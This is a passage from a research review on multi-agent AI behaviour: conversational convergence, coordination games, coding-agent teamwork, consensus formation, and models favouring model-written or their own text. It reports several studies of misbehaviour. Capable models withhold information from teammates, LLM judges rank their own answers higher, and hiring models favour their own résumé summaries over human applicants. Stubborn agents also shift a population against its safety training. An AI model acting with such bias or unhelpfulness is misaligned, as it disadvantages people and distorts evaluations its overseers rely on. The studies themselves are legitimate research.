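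Conversations between copies of one model started out similar across models, then drifted towards different regions for different models. Ko and Geiping measured this separation by dividing the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of its nearest neighbouring model by the spread of the model's own messages. The ratio was above one for all eight models they scored, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, which they took as evidence of separate regions.

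But this measure can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. Two models with identical endings would score about 2, and four of the eight scored less. The score is convincing for Gemini Flash but not for most of the others. Better evidence comes from repeated runs, which ended in comparable regions, and from debates without assigned sides, where the models still drifted apart.

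When different models debated each other, their endings usually moved closer together. Ko and Geiping measured this with a contraction score:

contraction = 1 − (distance between the two models' endings when they debate each other) / (distance between their endings when each debates a copy)

Contraction averaged 23.6% over 17 pairings, so the models kept most of their differences. The largest contraction, 68.0%, was between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, the only pairing from a single developer. GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini Flash came next at 52.7%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash moved very slightly apart. One same-developer pairing is too few to show that related models converge more.

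Some models moved further toward their partners than others. On a scale from 0 (the model ended where it does with its own copy) to 1 (it ended where its partner usually does), GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Part of this movement may be chance. If a model's debate with its copy ended unusually far from the partner's region, almost any new debate would end closer. But the models also picked up recognisable habits from their partners. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. Models used more flattery when paired with Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5.

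But similar wording doesn't mean the agents agree. After every turn, Ko and Geiping had the agents fill in a questionnaire about their position. Against other models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to move towards neutrality whichever side they started on, while Grok kept an extreme position even when its messages came to resemble its partner's.

Agreement varied just as much in debates between copies of the same model. A language model judge scored agreement from 0 to 1, giving copies of Nemotron an average of 0.84 and copies of Grok 4.1 an average of 0.12. The partners were identical in both cases, so their similarity can't explain the difference, which must come from how inclined each model is to agree.

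## Groups of agents compared with groups of people

Agents in a group can follow a majority, divide up roles or all react at once to the same news, so results from pairs may not carry over to committees, forums or software teams. Few group studies include people, and those few have conflicting results on whether agents coordinate more smoothly.

### Conversations that stay close to where they began

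In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or roles. They did this three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents kept using new words throughout, but their range of meaning stayed small.

The team measured meaning by converting each ten-round stretch of conversation into a list of numbers, as Ko and Geiping did with debate messages. The distance between two stretches was one minus the cosine similarity of their lists. Stretches in the last 500 rounds were, on average, only 0.192 from the first ten rounds.

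Kong and colleagues call this "semantic collapse", though how much the conversations narrowed over time depends on the measure. The variety among short passages fell only from 0.716 in the first third of a conversation to 0.696 in the last. The change was clearer in a separate analysis that sorted words into topics, where the effective number of topics per stretch fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

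As a human baseline, the team used discussions of six questions on Reddit's AskReddit forum. They gave the same questions to three-agent groups built on four models and compared the first 20,000 tokens of each discussion on two measures.

- **Distance from the start** is the average distance between each 200-token passage and the first one. It was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for models, a difference of 0.140.
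- **The normalised Vendi score** estimates how many distinct meanings a set of passages contains and divides that by the number of passages. Twenty identical passages would score 0.05 and twenty unrelated ones would score 1. People scored 0.562 and models 0.249, a difference of 0.313. Twenty passages from people therefore had about as much variety as 11 unrelated ones, and twenty from models about as much as five.

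The Reddit threads had more contributors than the three-agent groups, which alone could make the threads more varied. Adjusting for this reduced the differences to 0.126 and 0.225. The adjustment is rough because it is based on six threads and no three-person discussions. Reddit users can also answer a question without reading the other replies, whereas the agents were responding to one another.

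Much of the gap between people and models was present by the second message, so long interaction can't have created that part. In a larger comparison with 2,000 Reddit threads, which weren't matched by topic, the distance between the first and second messages was 0.690 among people and 0.283 among models. By the 92nd message, the distances were 0.748 and 0.458. Differences in message length explain part of the gap, but at most slightly more than a third.

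These measures also provide little information about agreement, since a group of agents or people can argue about one subject throughout a conversation or move through ten without a dispute.

### Different partners, or no partner

Kong and colleagues put GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 into one group and ran it three times. Late in the conversation, the mixed group was less diverse than the average of the three same-model groups. Its diversity was 0.249, compared with 0.219 for copies of DeepSeek-V3, 0.346 for copies of GPT-4-mini and 0.405 for copies of Phi-4. Mixing models should have made the conversations more diverse if they narrowed because the partners were copies.

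The team also ran single models without a partner, each continuing from its own earlier output. Their distance from the start rose early and then levelled off, much as it did in groups. For all four models, the result did not differ significantly from that of three copies. Because the pattern appears without a partner, similarity between partners can't be its only cause.

Kong and colleagues suggest that the cause is feedback. What a model has already written becomes part of its input, which makes similar text more likely. When they replayed conversations through Llama 3 8B, parts of the network that retrieve and repeat earlier sequences became more active as the conversation went on. This process could reduce variety as easily when one model writes alone as when several hold a discussion.

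Neither control rules out similarity entirely. A model working alone reads text that fits its own habits perfectly. Models from three developers may still be fairly similar, since models from different developers often make the same mistakes. A stronger test would replace one of the three agents with a person.

Agreeableness doesn't seem to explain the narrowing either. The team reduced a measure of sycophancy in Llama 3 8B by 58% by altering the model's internal activity, but its conversations became no more diverse. The alteration was crude, though, because the altered model answered no when asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, and then called the statement a mathematical fact.

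The models did not come to sound like one another. A program trained on short conversations identified which of the five models had written a given round. Its accuracy was 93.0% over the first 200 rounds and 99.0% over the last 200. Each model settled into its own region, as some did in the two-party debates.

### More cohesion, and perhaps less creativity

*Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* used the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which players tell a story together by acting as its characters. The researchers used 985 human games as a baseline and simulated seven games with language models, copying the characters, opening scene and turn order of particular human games. These games had five to seven players and lasted 69 to 502 turns.

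The agents' games scored higher for cohesion and lower for creativity than people's games, with both measured from the text. Giving the agents simple personas did not make them match people. The hypothesis predicts higher cohesion, but seven games is a very small sample, and the researchers call the work preliminary. Cohesion is also an ambiguous measure of smoothness, since human players who joke about something outside the story may still be getting along well.

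A much larger experiment found the opposite for creativity. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 341 ideas from 114 human teams with 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents. The teams worked on problems such as plastic waste and staff turnover. Five people rated every idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a creativity score. AI teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151. The ideas were about equally useful, but the AI teams' ideas were much more novel.

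Most of this advantage came from the competence of the individual models. A single model working alone scored between 0.253 and 0.306, well above the human teams, and the best form of group discussion raised that to between 0.298 and 0.345.

The two findings may be compatible, because one study measured the language of a long game and the other had people judge finished ideas. Rating ideas one at a time may also miss how similar they are. If ten AI teams all propose similar schemes for plastic waste, each scheme can still look original beside the human proposals.

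### When everyone corrects the same error

Some tasks require group members to behave differently from one another. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studies one such task. Each player submits a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. Players can't communicate or see one another's numbers. After each round, they all learn either that the total was too high or too low (directional feedback) or exactly how far off it was (numerical feedback).

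The human data came from an earlier experiment with 18 groups of two to 17 people. Each group played ten games. Maini and colleagues gave the same targets to groups of the same sizes built on older DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama models. The table shows the average number of rounds needed to reach the target. Games stopped after 15 rounds, and unsolved games count as 15 rounds.

| Group size and feedback | People | Groups of one model, fastest to slowest | Groups of different models |
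|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 players, numerical | 4.3 | 5.0 to 11.3 | 13.8 |
| 2–3 players, directional | 9.3 | 6.7 to 9.0 | 8.4 |
| 4–7 players, numerical | 8.7 | 8.1 to 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 4–7 players, directional | 10.8 | 7.6 to 12.5 | 11.0 |
| 10–17 players, numerical | 11.1 | 11.6 to 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 10–17 players, directional | 12.9 | 12.4 to 14.6 | 14.1 |

One exception to people's advantage was in the smallest groups with directional feedback, where every kind of model group was faster than the human groups. But people did much better when they knew the exact error, while many of the model groups did worse.

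If three players learn that their total is 30 too low and each adds 30, the total becomes 60 too high. If each then subtracts 60, it becomes 120 too low. They would correct the original error if each added 10, or if one added 30 while the others kept their numbers. For every 10 points of error, human groups changed their total by 7.7 points on average, and model groups by 13.9.

Some people also learned to keep their number unchanged. In the largest groups, 19% of players did so for a whole game with numerical feedback, which left fewer people making corrections. No model did this in any condition. For each additional game they played, human groups also needed 0.57 fewer rounds with numerical feedback and 0.91 fewer with directional feedback, while most model groups barely improved.

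Mixing models did not help, although the problem resembles the trouble that copies of one model have in anti-coordination games. Mixed groups switched numbers about as readily as single-model groups, and among the smallest groups with numerical feedback, they were slower than any single-model group. So these models shared a tendency to change numbers, and differences between developers did not produce a useful division of roles. Training can change this tendency, as Maini and colleagues successfully trained a small Qwen model to keep its number more often.

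### Programmers who cannot see each other's work

In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a coding agent each had to add a different feature to the same program. They worked in separate copies of the program and could message each other at any time. Software then merged their changes and tested both features. Most of the 652 tasks required the agents to change overlapping code.

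Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that had to add both features. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly raise their success. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, so the merged program failed. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes another case in which one agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a conflict, and the partner acknowledged the warning but carried on with the plan.

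Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts and looked for the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other worked as if it hadn't been told. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in the other 26%, the agents did not share information or answer questions properly. The agents ran on the same model, but they evidently couldn't anticipate each other's code well enough to make up for these failures.

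The experiment shows that agents can hinder each other, but it doesn't show that people would do better. Khatua and colleagues contrast their results with human teams, where extra members usually help, but no human pairs attempted these tasks. Two programmers who couldn't see each other's work might also do worse than one programmer who knew the whole plan. The models are also more than a year old, and in Anthropic's game-writing experiment a newer model worked better in larger teams.

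Sometimes agents fail because they don't help each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were told to maximise their group's revenue and could share information without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers automated one side of the agents' communication to separate unwillingness from inability, and found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. A small reward for sharing improved these models' results, whereas less competent models benefited more from explicit procedures.

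### Consensus among agents alone

Other studies measure how readily a population of agents reaches consensus but include no people, so they can't show whether people would agree more slowly under the same rules.

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent one of two arbitrary opinions. They then repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it every other agent's current opinion and asked it to choose again. They did not instruct the agents to agree with one another. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement, while GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

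For nearly every model, one formula gave the probability P that an agent would choose the first opinion:

P = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second, and the function tanh converts any number to a value between −1 and 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. An agent then chooses the first opinion 50% of the time if its β is 0, 60% if its β is 1, and 82% if its β is 3.75.

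A group reaches full agreement quickly only if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

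The title's "human scale" refers to Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain about 200 relationships. Nobody played this game with 200 people, and people who could see a complete, up-to-date list of everyone's choices might also agree quickly in groups of 1,000. Each simulated group ran on a single model, but the formula applies to any agents that follow majorities this strongly, even if they run on models from different developers.

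In an interview for Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo described the setup as having "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer" and warned against reading it as evidence that agents can collaborate on complex tasks. Dolan also reports a follow-up in which the questions had correct answers. Models judged the lengths of lines perfectly when alone, but began to give wrong answers when told that a group had chosen them. People did the same in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, so the result doesn't show that models conform more than people.

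In another follow-up, a few stubborn agents moved a whole population to an opinion that went against the models' safety training. The population kept that opinion after the stubborn agents left.

### Which answer a population settles on

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words and score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings but never sees the whole group. To simulate very large populations, the researchers extracted a model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, then drew choices from those probabilities.

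Populations almost always reached consensus, and beyond a certain size they always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. Populations sometimes settled on a word that individual agents had not favoured. For instance, Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" when they had no memories, but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

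Different models also settled on different words. Given "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi chose "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama chose "his", although the individual agents had started with nearly the same preferences. Two populations could therefore each agree smoothly among themselves but disagree when they met. Flint and colleagues didn't test this, because they used only one model per population.

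Who talks to whom also matters. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Each agent held an opinion from 0 to 6 and debated with its neighbours in a network. Its opinion moved one step closer to a neighbour's if it accepted the neighbour's argument, and one step away if it rejected it.

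Opinions converged more readily when agents had neighbours who disagreed with them, while separate camps could survive when agents were mostly connected to others who shared their initial view. The two models tested also behaved differently in comparable networks. Under these rules, agents running a model that accepts most arguments will converge even if they have nothing else in common. Drift towards agreement in such debates may therefore come from agreeableness. Testing whether the drift is unusually strong would require a comparison with a population of people under the same network and rules.

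### Agents in public

Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents post and reply there while people look on. Its agents have different owners, instructions and tools, so it could show whether agents converge outside simulations. But owners can tell their agents what to post, and readers can't easily tell when they have. If two agents write alike, their owners may have given them similar instructions.

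Agents built on the same model may write alike without reading each other's posts, so similar posts would not prove that agents influence one another, even if no humans were involved. Chen, Guan and Jeong's comparison of actual and random messages could help to distinguish influence from this shared style if it left out replies that a person had dictated.

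## Whether models prefer text written by models

An agent that shops, hires or reviews has to choose between texts before it deals with anyone. If it prefers texts written by models, people may lose out even when their offers are just as good. This bias might also make dealings between agents smoother, which would be a case of in-group preference. But most of the evidence covers only the choice of text.

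### The same product described twice

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method economists use to detect discrimination. In one earlier study, Swedish employers received identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names, so a difference in their replies could only come from the name. Laurito and colleagues kept the item on offer the same and varied who described it. They didn't tell the choosing model who wrote each description, so it could only infer this from the writing.

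The study used human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) then wrote their own versions. For products, the models worked from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For papers, they read everything except the abstract and had to keep to a similar length. For films, they received only the title and year.

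Each of the five models then chose between a human-written version and a model-written one when recommending a product, picking a paper for a literature review or picking a film to buy. Each pair appeared twice, once in each order. Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of text, made the same choices without knowing which versions a model had written.

| Text | People chose the model's version | Models chose the model's version |
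|---|---|---|
| Products, written by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, written by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, written by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, written by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, written by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, written by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap between models' and people's preference for model-written text is widest for product descriptions. In an earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 chose its own product descriptions 88% of the time, while people chose them 28% of the time. The human figure in the published version is higher, but the gap is still more than 50 percentage points.

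Models might choose model-written text because it is better written. Laurito and colleagues used human choices to estimate how much of the preference this could explain. People also preferred GPT-4's paper abstracts, so better writing probably accounts for part of the models' 78% preference. In 2024 the team called the result for papers inconclusive, but in the published version they interpreted the 17-point gap between models and people as a sign of bias. Six human raters are too few to show which interpretation is right. Models may also notice real merits that people miss, and an abstract's style gives some indication of how well the paper is written. In the film experiment, the models wrote from memory, so their summaries may have differed from the human ones in content as well as style.

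The order of the two texts mattered too. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first product description 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with film summaries. Because every pair appeared in both orders, this habit can't create a preference for model-written text, but it can hide one. Suppose a model picks the first text in 80% of cases regardless of content, and picks the model-written text in 90% of the rest. It will pick the model-written text in only 58% of all cases (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9).

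### A shared taste

Every model in the experiment judged its own text and that of the other four, so the results can also show whether models favour their own writing in particular. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the original counts and applied the same calculation that gives the similarity effect in a cross-play table.

Models chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of text, the rate was 1.9 percentage points higher for a model's own writing than for other models' writing, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. A five-point difference would almost certainly have shown up in the data, but a difference of two or three points could easily have gone undetected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same developer,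 showed no extra preference for each other's text.

Žatuchin also found that the order of the texts can strongly distort a result. Llama chose its own product descriptions only 63% of the time, but in 72% of the pairs its choice depended on the order. In the pairs where it chose the same text in both orders, it chose its own 83% of the time.

So these models preferred model-written text to human text, but it made little difference which model had written it. This fits the earlier finding that rival developers' models make many of the same mistakes. It also means that replacing a copy with another developer's model would hardly have weakened the preference.

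An older experiment by Tan and others, which Žatuchin re-analysed, did find a clear advantage for a model's own text. Four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. But a model's own passage repeats the answer the model would have given without it, so the model may have relied on the passage because of that match.

All five models in the 2025 study are now several generations old. More recent evidence on human and model-written text comes from different tasks. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) tested Llama and Gemma models of several sizes as judges of summaries. It reports that they preferred model-written summaries, including those by smaller models, to human ones, and more strongly when the two shared less wording. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports that, compared with human experts, models gave higher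 scores to their own feedback on students' work and lower scores to teaching assistants' feedback. Neither result shows how the newest models would choose between the original product descriptions.

### Résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models strongly preferred their own writing when comparing résumés, which could keep people from getting jobs. They used 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were in wide use. Nine models each read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and picked the stronger candidate.

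Xu and colleagues measured bias as the share of comparisons in which a model chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the human one. Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by 26 to 98 percentage points.

Because the models' summaries might be better written, the team adjusted for features such as length, tone, grammar and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. After this adjustment, five larger models had biases of 67 to 82 points. GPT-4o had the largest, which means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time over a human one with the same measured features. The smaller Mistral 7B had a bias of 28 points, and the very small Llama 3.2 1B had none.

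The team also recruited 18 people to compare summaries, with three people for each pairing of authors. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when people had judged the human version better. This check is more direct than the statistical one, but it covers only 30 pairs per person.

The summaries may also have differed in how much information they contained. In one published example, the applicant's summary mentioned a wish to work in customer service and a friendly attitude. GPT-4o's version listed languages, a degree and previous jobs, all taken from elsewhere in the résumé. A recruiter who saw only the two summaries could reasonably prefer GPT-4o's.

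Another version of the experiment largely removes this problem. The models only polished the human summary, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. The bias was smaller, but the published coefficients still imply 47 to 69 points for the same five models. Differences in facts therefore can't explain the whole preference, although the polished summaries may still be better.

As in the product experiment, models favoured their own text much less when the alternative came from another model. After the statistical adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 points over Llama's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama showed little preference. When the team used people's judgements of quality instead, none of these differences was statistically significant.

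To estimate the practical effect, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Each pool contained two versions of five candidates, one with a human summary and one with a summary by the model doing the selection. The model picked four of the ten versions. Depending on the occupation, the versions with its own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist.

Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced the bias from 79 to 30 points for Llama, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. Letting two very small models vote alongside the main one reduced the bias to between 23 and 30 points. The small models had little or no preference for their own text, so their votes may have diluted the bias without improving the choice of candidates.

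### When a judge votes for its own mistakes

Developers often use one model, called a judge, to grade the answers of others. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over comparable output from others. It is hard to establish without comparing answers of similar quality, because a judge that writes the best answers should often choose its own.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests for self-preference by comparing each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three other models. Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of cases, while Llama preferred Qwen's in 50.0%. The outside majority preferred Qwen's in 54.5%, so the gap between Qwen and Llama is not enough to show that Qwen favoured its own answers. On a sample of 100 questions answered by a different pair of models, the outside verdict matched people's choices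 74% of the time.

Even when a study corrects for the quality of the answers, a judge may vote for its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is wrong. A judge that couldn't solve a question will also have trouble recognising the right answer.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) introduces an evaluator quality baseline, a four-step method for separating this confusion from self-preference.

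1. Find a question on which the judge gave a worse answer than some reference model.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own worse answer over the reference.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first and average the differences over many questions.

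On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62.0%, compared with about 42.7% for other models' wrong answers, a self-preference of 19.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 points more than for other models' wrong answers.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments in this way, with 37,448 comparisons. Confusion accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method measured, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. GPT-4's preference reversed when it judged news summaries: it was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones.

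The baseline also changes which models appear biased. Chen and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen2.5 model overrated its own answers by 41.7 points and a much larger one by only 2.1. On the same set of open-ended requests, Roytburg and colleagues found no self-preference in the smallest model after the correction, but 9.2 points in the larger one and 11.9 in an even larger one. The smallest model had apparently overrated its answers because it judged poorly, not because it favored its own work.

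These results don't undermine the evidence that models prefer model-written text to human text. Both answers in the comparison come from models, so any general preference for model-written text applies equally to both. Confusion also explains the product choices poorly, because a confused judge would choose the model's version about half the time, not 89%.

### The same answer under different judges

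While the baseline has the same judge rate different answers, two other studies had different judges rate the same answer, and both still found a bias.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four model families in 9,312 judgements. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders. No judge rated its own answers, so the study measured favouritism towards other models in the judge's family rather than towards the judge itself. In the table, support is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, with ties counting as half a win. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

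| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points | Its own judge's support for it minus that judge's support for other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The last column reflects answer quality as well as bias. Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks fair partly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Comparing different judges on the same family's answers removes this difference in quality. In that comparison, all four families scored higher with a related judge, by 6.7 points on average.

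Awuni and colleagues also had people judge some of the answers without knowing their origin. The family effect barely changed after adjusting for the verdicts on which two people agreed. The true preference may be stronger than 6.7 points, because the study counted a pair as a tie when the model judge's choice changed with the order of the answers. This happened in 55.4% of pairs, and it would hide any preference in them.

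*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models showed a similar bias towards their own answers. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. To measure this bias, the team subtracted the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven gave it.

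All eight models favoured their own text, by 1.22 places on average. The preference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the same models ranked simulated consultations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear change as the conversations grew longer.

How often a judge ranks itself first would have been a misleading measure of its bias toward its own answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, and it placed itself 0.97 places higher than they did. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of the competing ones, yet it placed itself 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

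Poor judgement could explain the smallest effects. A judge that ranked at random would place every answer at 4.5 on average, so it would appear to favour its own answers if they were weak. The other judges placed Qwen 3.8 27B's answers at about 7, so a little randomness could explain why it placed them 0.32 places higher. Randomness can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which placed its own answers at about 1.7 while the others placed them at about 4.7.

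Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with physicians' verdicts, so GPT-5.6 Sol could in principle have been right and the other seven wrong. The study also included no human-written answers. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested newer models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon) on 90 model-written texts and again found some self-preference.

These studies disagree less than they seem to. The evaluator quality baseline removed about 99% of the apparent self-preference in mathematics, but only 79% on open-ended requests and 68% on questions about truthfulness. The two studies that changed the judge used mostly open-ended questions, where judges can reasonably value different things. For example, a model that writes cautious answers may also prefer cautious answers from others, so it would rank its own highly without favoring them because it wrote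 them.

This kind of bias can distort measurements of smoothness, because a grader related to the agent can score its conversations as smoother when nothing in them has changed. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent ran on GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.1 rated the agent's conversations more favourably than the people who had taken part in them did. A preference for text from its own model family may have contributed to the difference.

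### Familiarity

One explanation for all these preferences is that judges favour text they find predictable. The usual measure of how well a model would have predicted a text is perplexity. For a text of n tokens to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model, and lower values mean more predictable text. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of one quarter, it is 4. Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Wataoka and others in which model judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did. According to Žatuchin, this was true regardless of who wrote the text.

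Awuni and colleagues tested whether predictability explains why judge models favor answers from their own model family. The published averages correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from the judge's own family and about 4 for answers from other families (lower perplexity means more predictable text). When the team added predictability to their statistical model, the coefficient for family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

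Familiarity would explain why a judge can favour its own text without recognising it. It would also explain why models from different developers have similar preferences, since text written by one should be fairly predictable to the others. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* uses familiarity to explain why using a different model as the judge doesn't remove the bias. Familiarity also fits another result from the medical study, where showing the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced their self-preference instead of increasing it.

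The evidence is still only correlational. Predictable text may also be clearer, so the judge may be responding to a real difference in quality. Žatuchin found no sign that models favoured their own product descriptions over those of other models, as they should have if familiarity were the whole explanation. Awuni and colleagues suggest a proper test, which would vary how predictable a text is to the judge while keeping its quality the same.

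Length is another possible cause. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with an improvement of 1.3 places. Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and others in which long answers scored well even when paired with unrelated questions. Length can't explain the whole preference, because the paper and résumé experiments both kept the models' texts to roughly the length of the human ones.

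Whether models favour familiar text or favour their own kind matters for the hypothesis. If they favour text that is predictable to them, a person could get the same treatment as an agent by having a model polish their message, and an agent with an unusual style would lose that advantage. If they favour their own kind, the treatment should depend on who they believe wrote the text.

### From choosing a text to working with its author

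None of these experiments measured how smoothly models interact. The judge made one decision and the text's author never replied, so they had no misunderstandings to resolve or terms to negotiate. An agent that prefers model-written listings will deal with other agents more often, but those dealings may go no better than its dealings with people.

To link the two, researchers would have to vary the wording inside an interaction. In a negotiation, for example, a person could write each offer, and a program could randomly send the agent either the original or a model's rewording with the same terms. The researchers would then compare how soon the agent accepts, how many questions it asks and how good the final deal is. They would also have to send both kinds of message to people, to check whether the rewording is simply clearer to everyone.

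The different measures would help identify the cause. If the agent accepted the same terms sooner but understood them no better, that would suggest it preferred the wording, whereas fewer questions and mistakes would suggest the wording helped it understand. The evidence for a link to text preference would be stronger still if the models that most prefer model-written text in a simple choice also gained most from the rewording.

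Existing experiments give little reason to assume the link exists. In the tangram game, copies of GPT-5 understood each other's first descriptions barely more often than mixed pairs did. In the diet debates, agents seemed to change their minds less often with other agents than with people.

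## What changes when a model is told who its partner is

An agent may treat its partner well because it believes the partner is another AI, whether or not that is true. Researchers can test this by changing who they tell the model its partner is, while keeping the partner's behaviour the same. If models get along only because they share knowledge and habits, what they are told should make no difference.

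### Points for one's own group

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) borrows a task from social psychology in which people often favour members of their own group, even when the groups are arbitrary. The team randomly split 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, into two equal groups. Each agent then divided points between two others, knowing only which group each belonged to.

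To divide the points, the agent picked one of 13 columns in a payoff table. These are four columns from one of the three tables:

| Recipient | Column 1 | Column 4 | Column 7 | Column 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the agent's own group | 18 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Member of the other group | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

When agents divided points between a member of their own group and an outsider, their average choice was column 4.17. Column 4 gives the insider three more points and the outsider three fewer than the equal split in column 7. When both recipients came from the same group, the average was about 6.9, close to the equal split. Agents favoured their own group even in a table where doing so reduced the total. Column 5 of that table gave the insider 4 points and took 5 from the outsider, while column 7 gave both nothing. The average choice there was 4.67.

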